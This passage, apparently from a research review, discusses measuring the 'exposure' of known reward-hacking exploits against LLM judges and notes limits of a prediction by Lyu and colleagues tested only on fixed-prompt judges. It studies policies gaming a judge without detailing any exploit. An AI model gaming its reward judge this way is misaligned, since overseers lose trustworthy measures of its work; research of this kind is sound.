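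To use exposure, a developer would sample answers from the starting policy, count known exploits, and test each exploit under all the wordings. This covers only exploits that someone has already thought of. Lyu and colleagues also tested their prediction only on judges with fixed prompts. Recording each exploit's exposure before the five-arm test would take little effort and would show whether the prediction holds when the wording varies.
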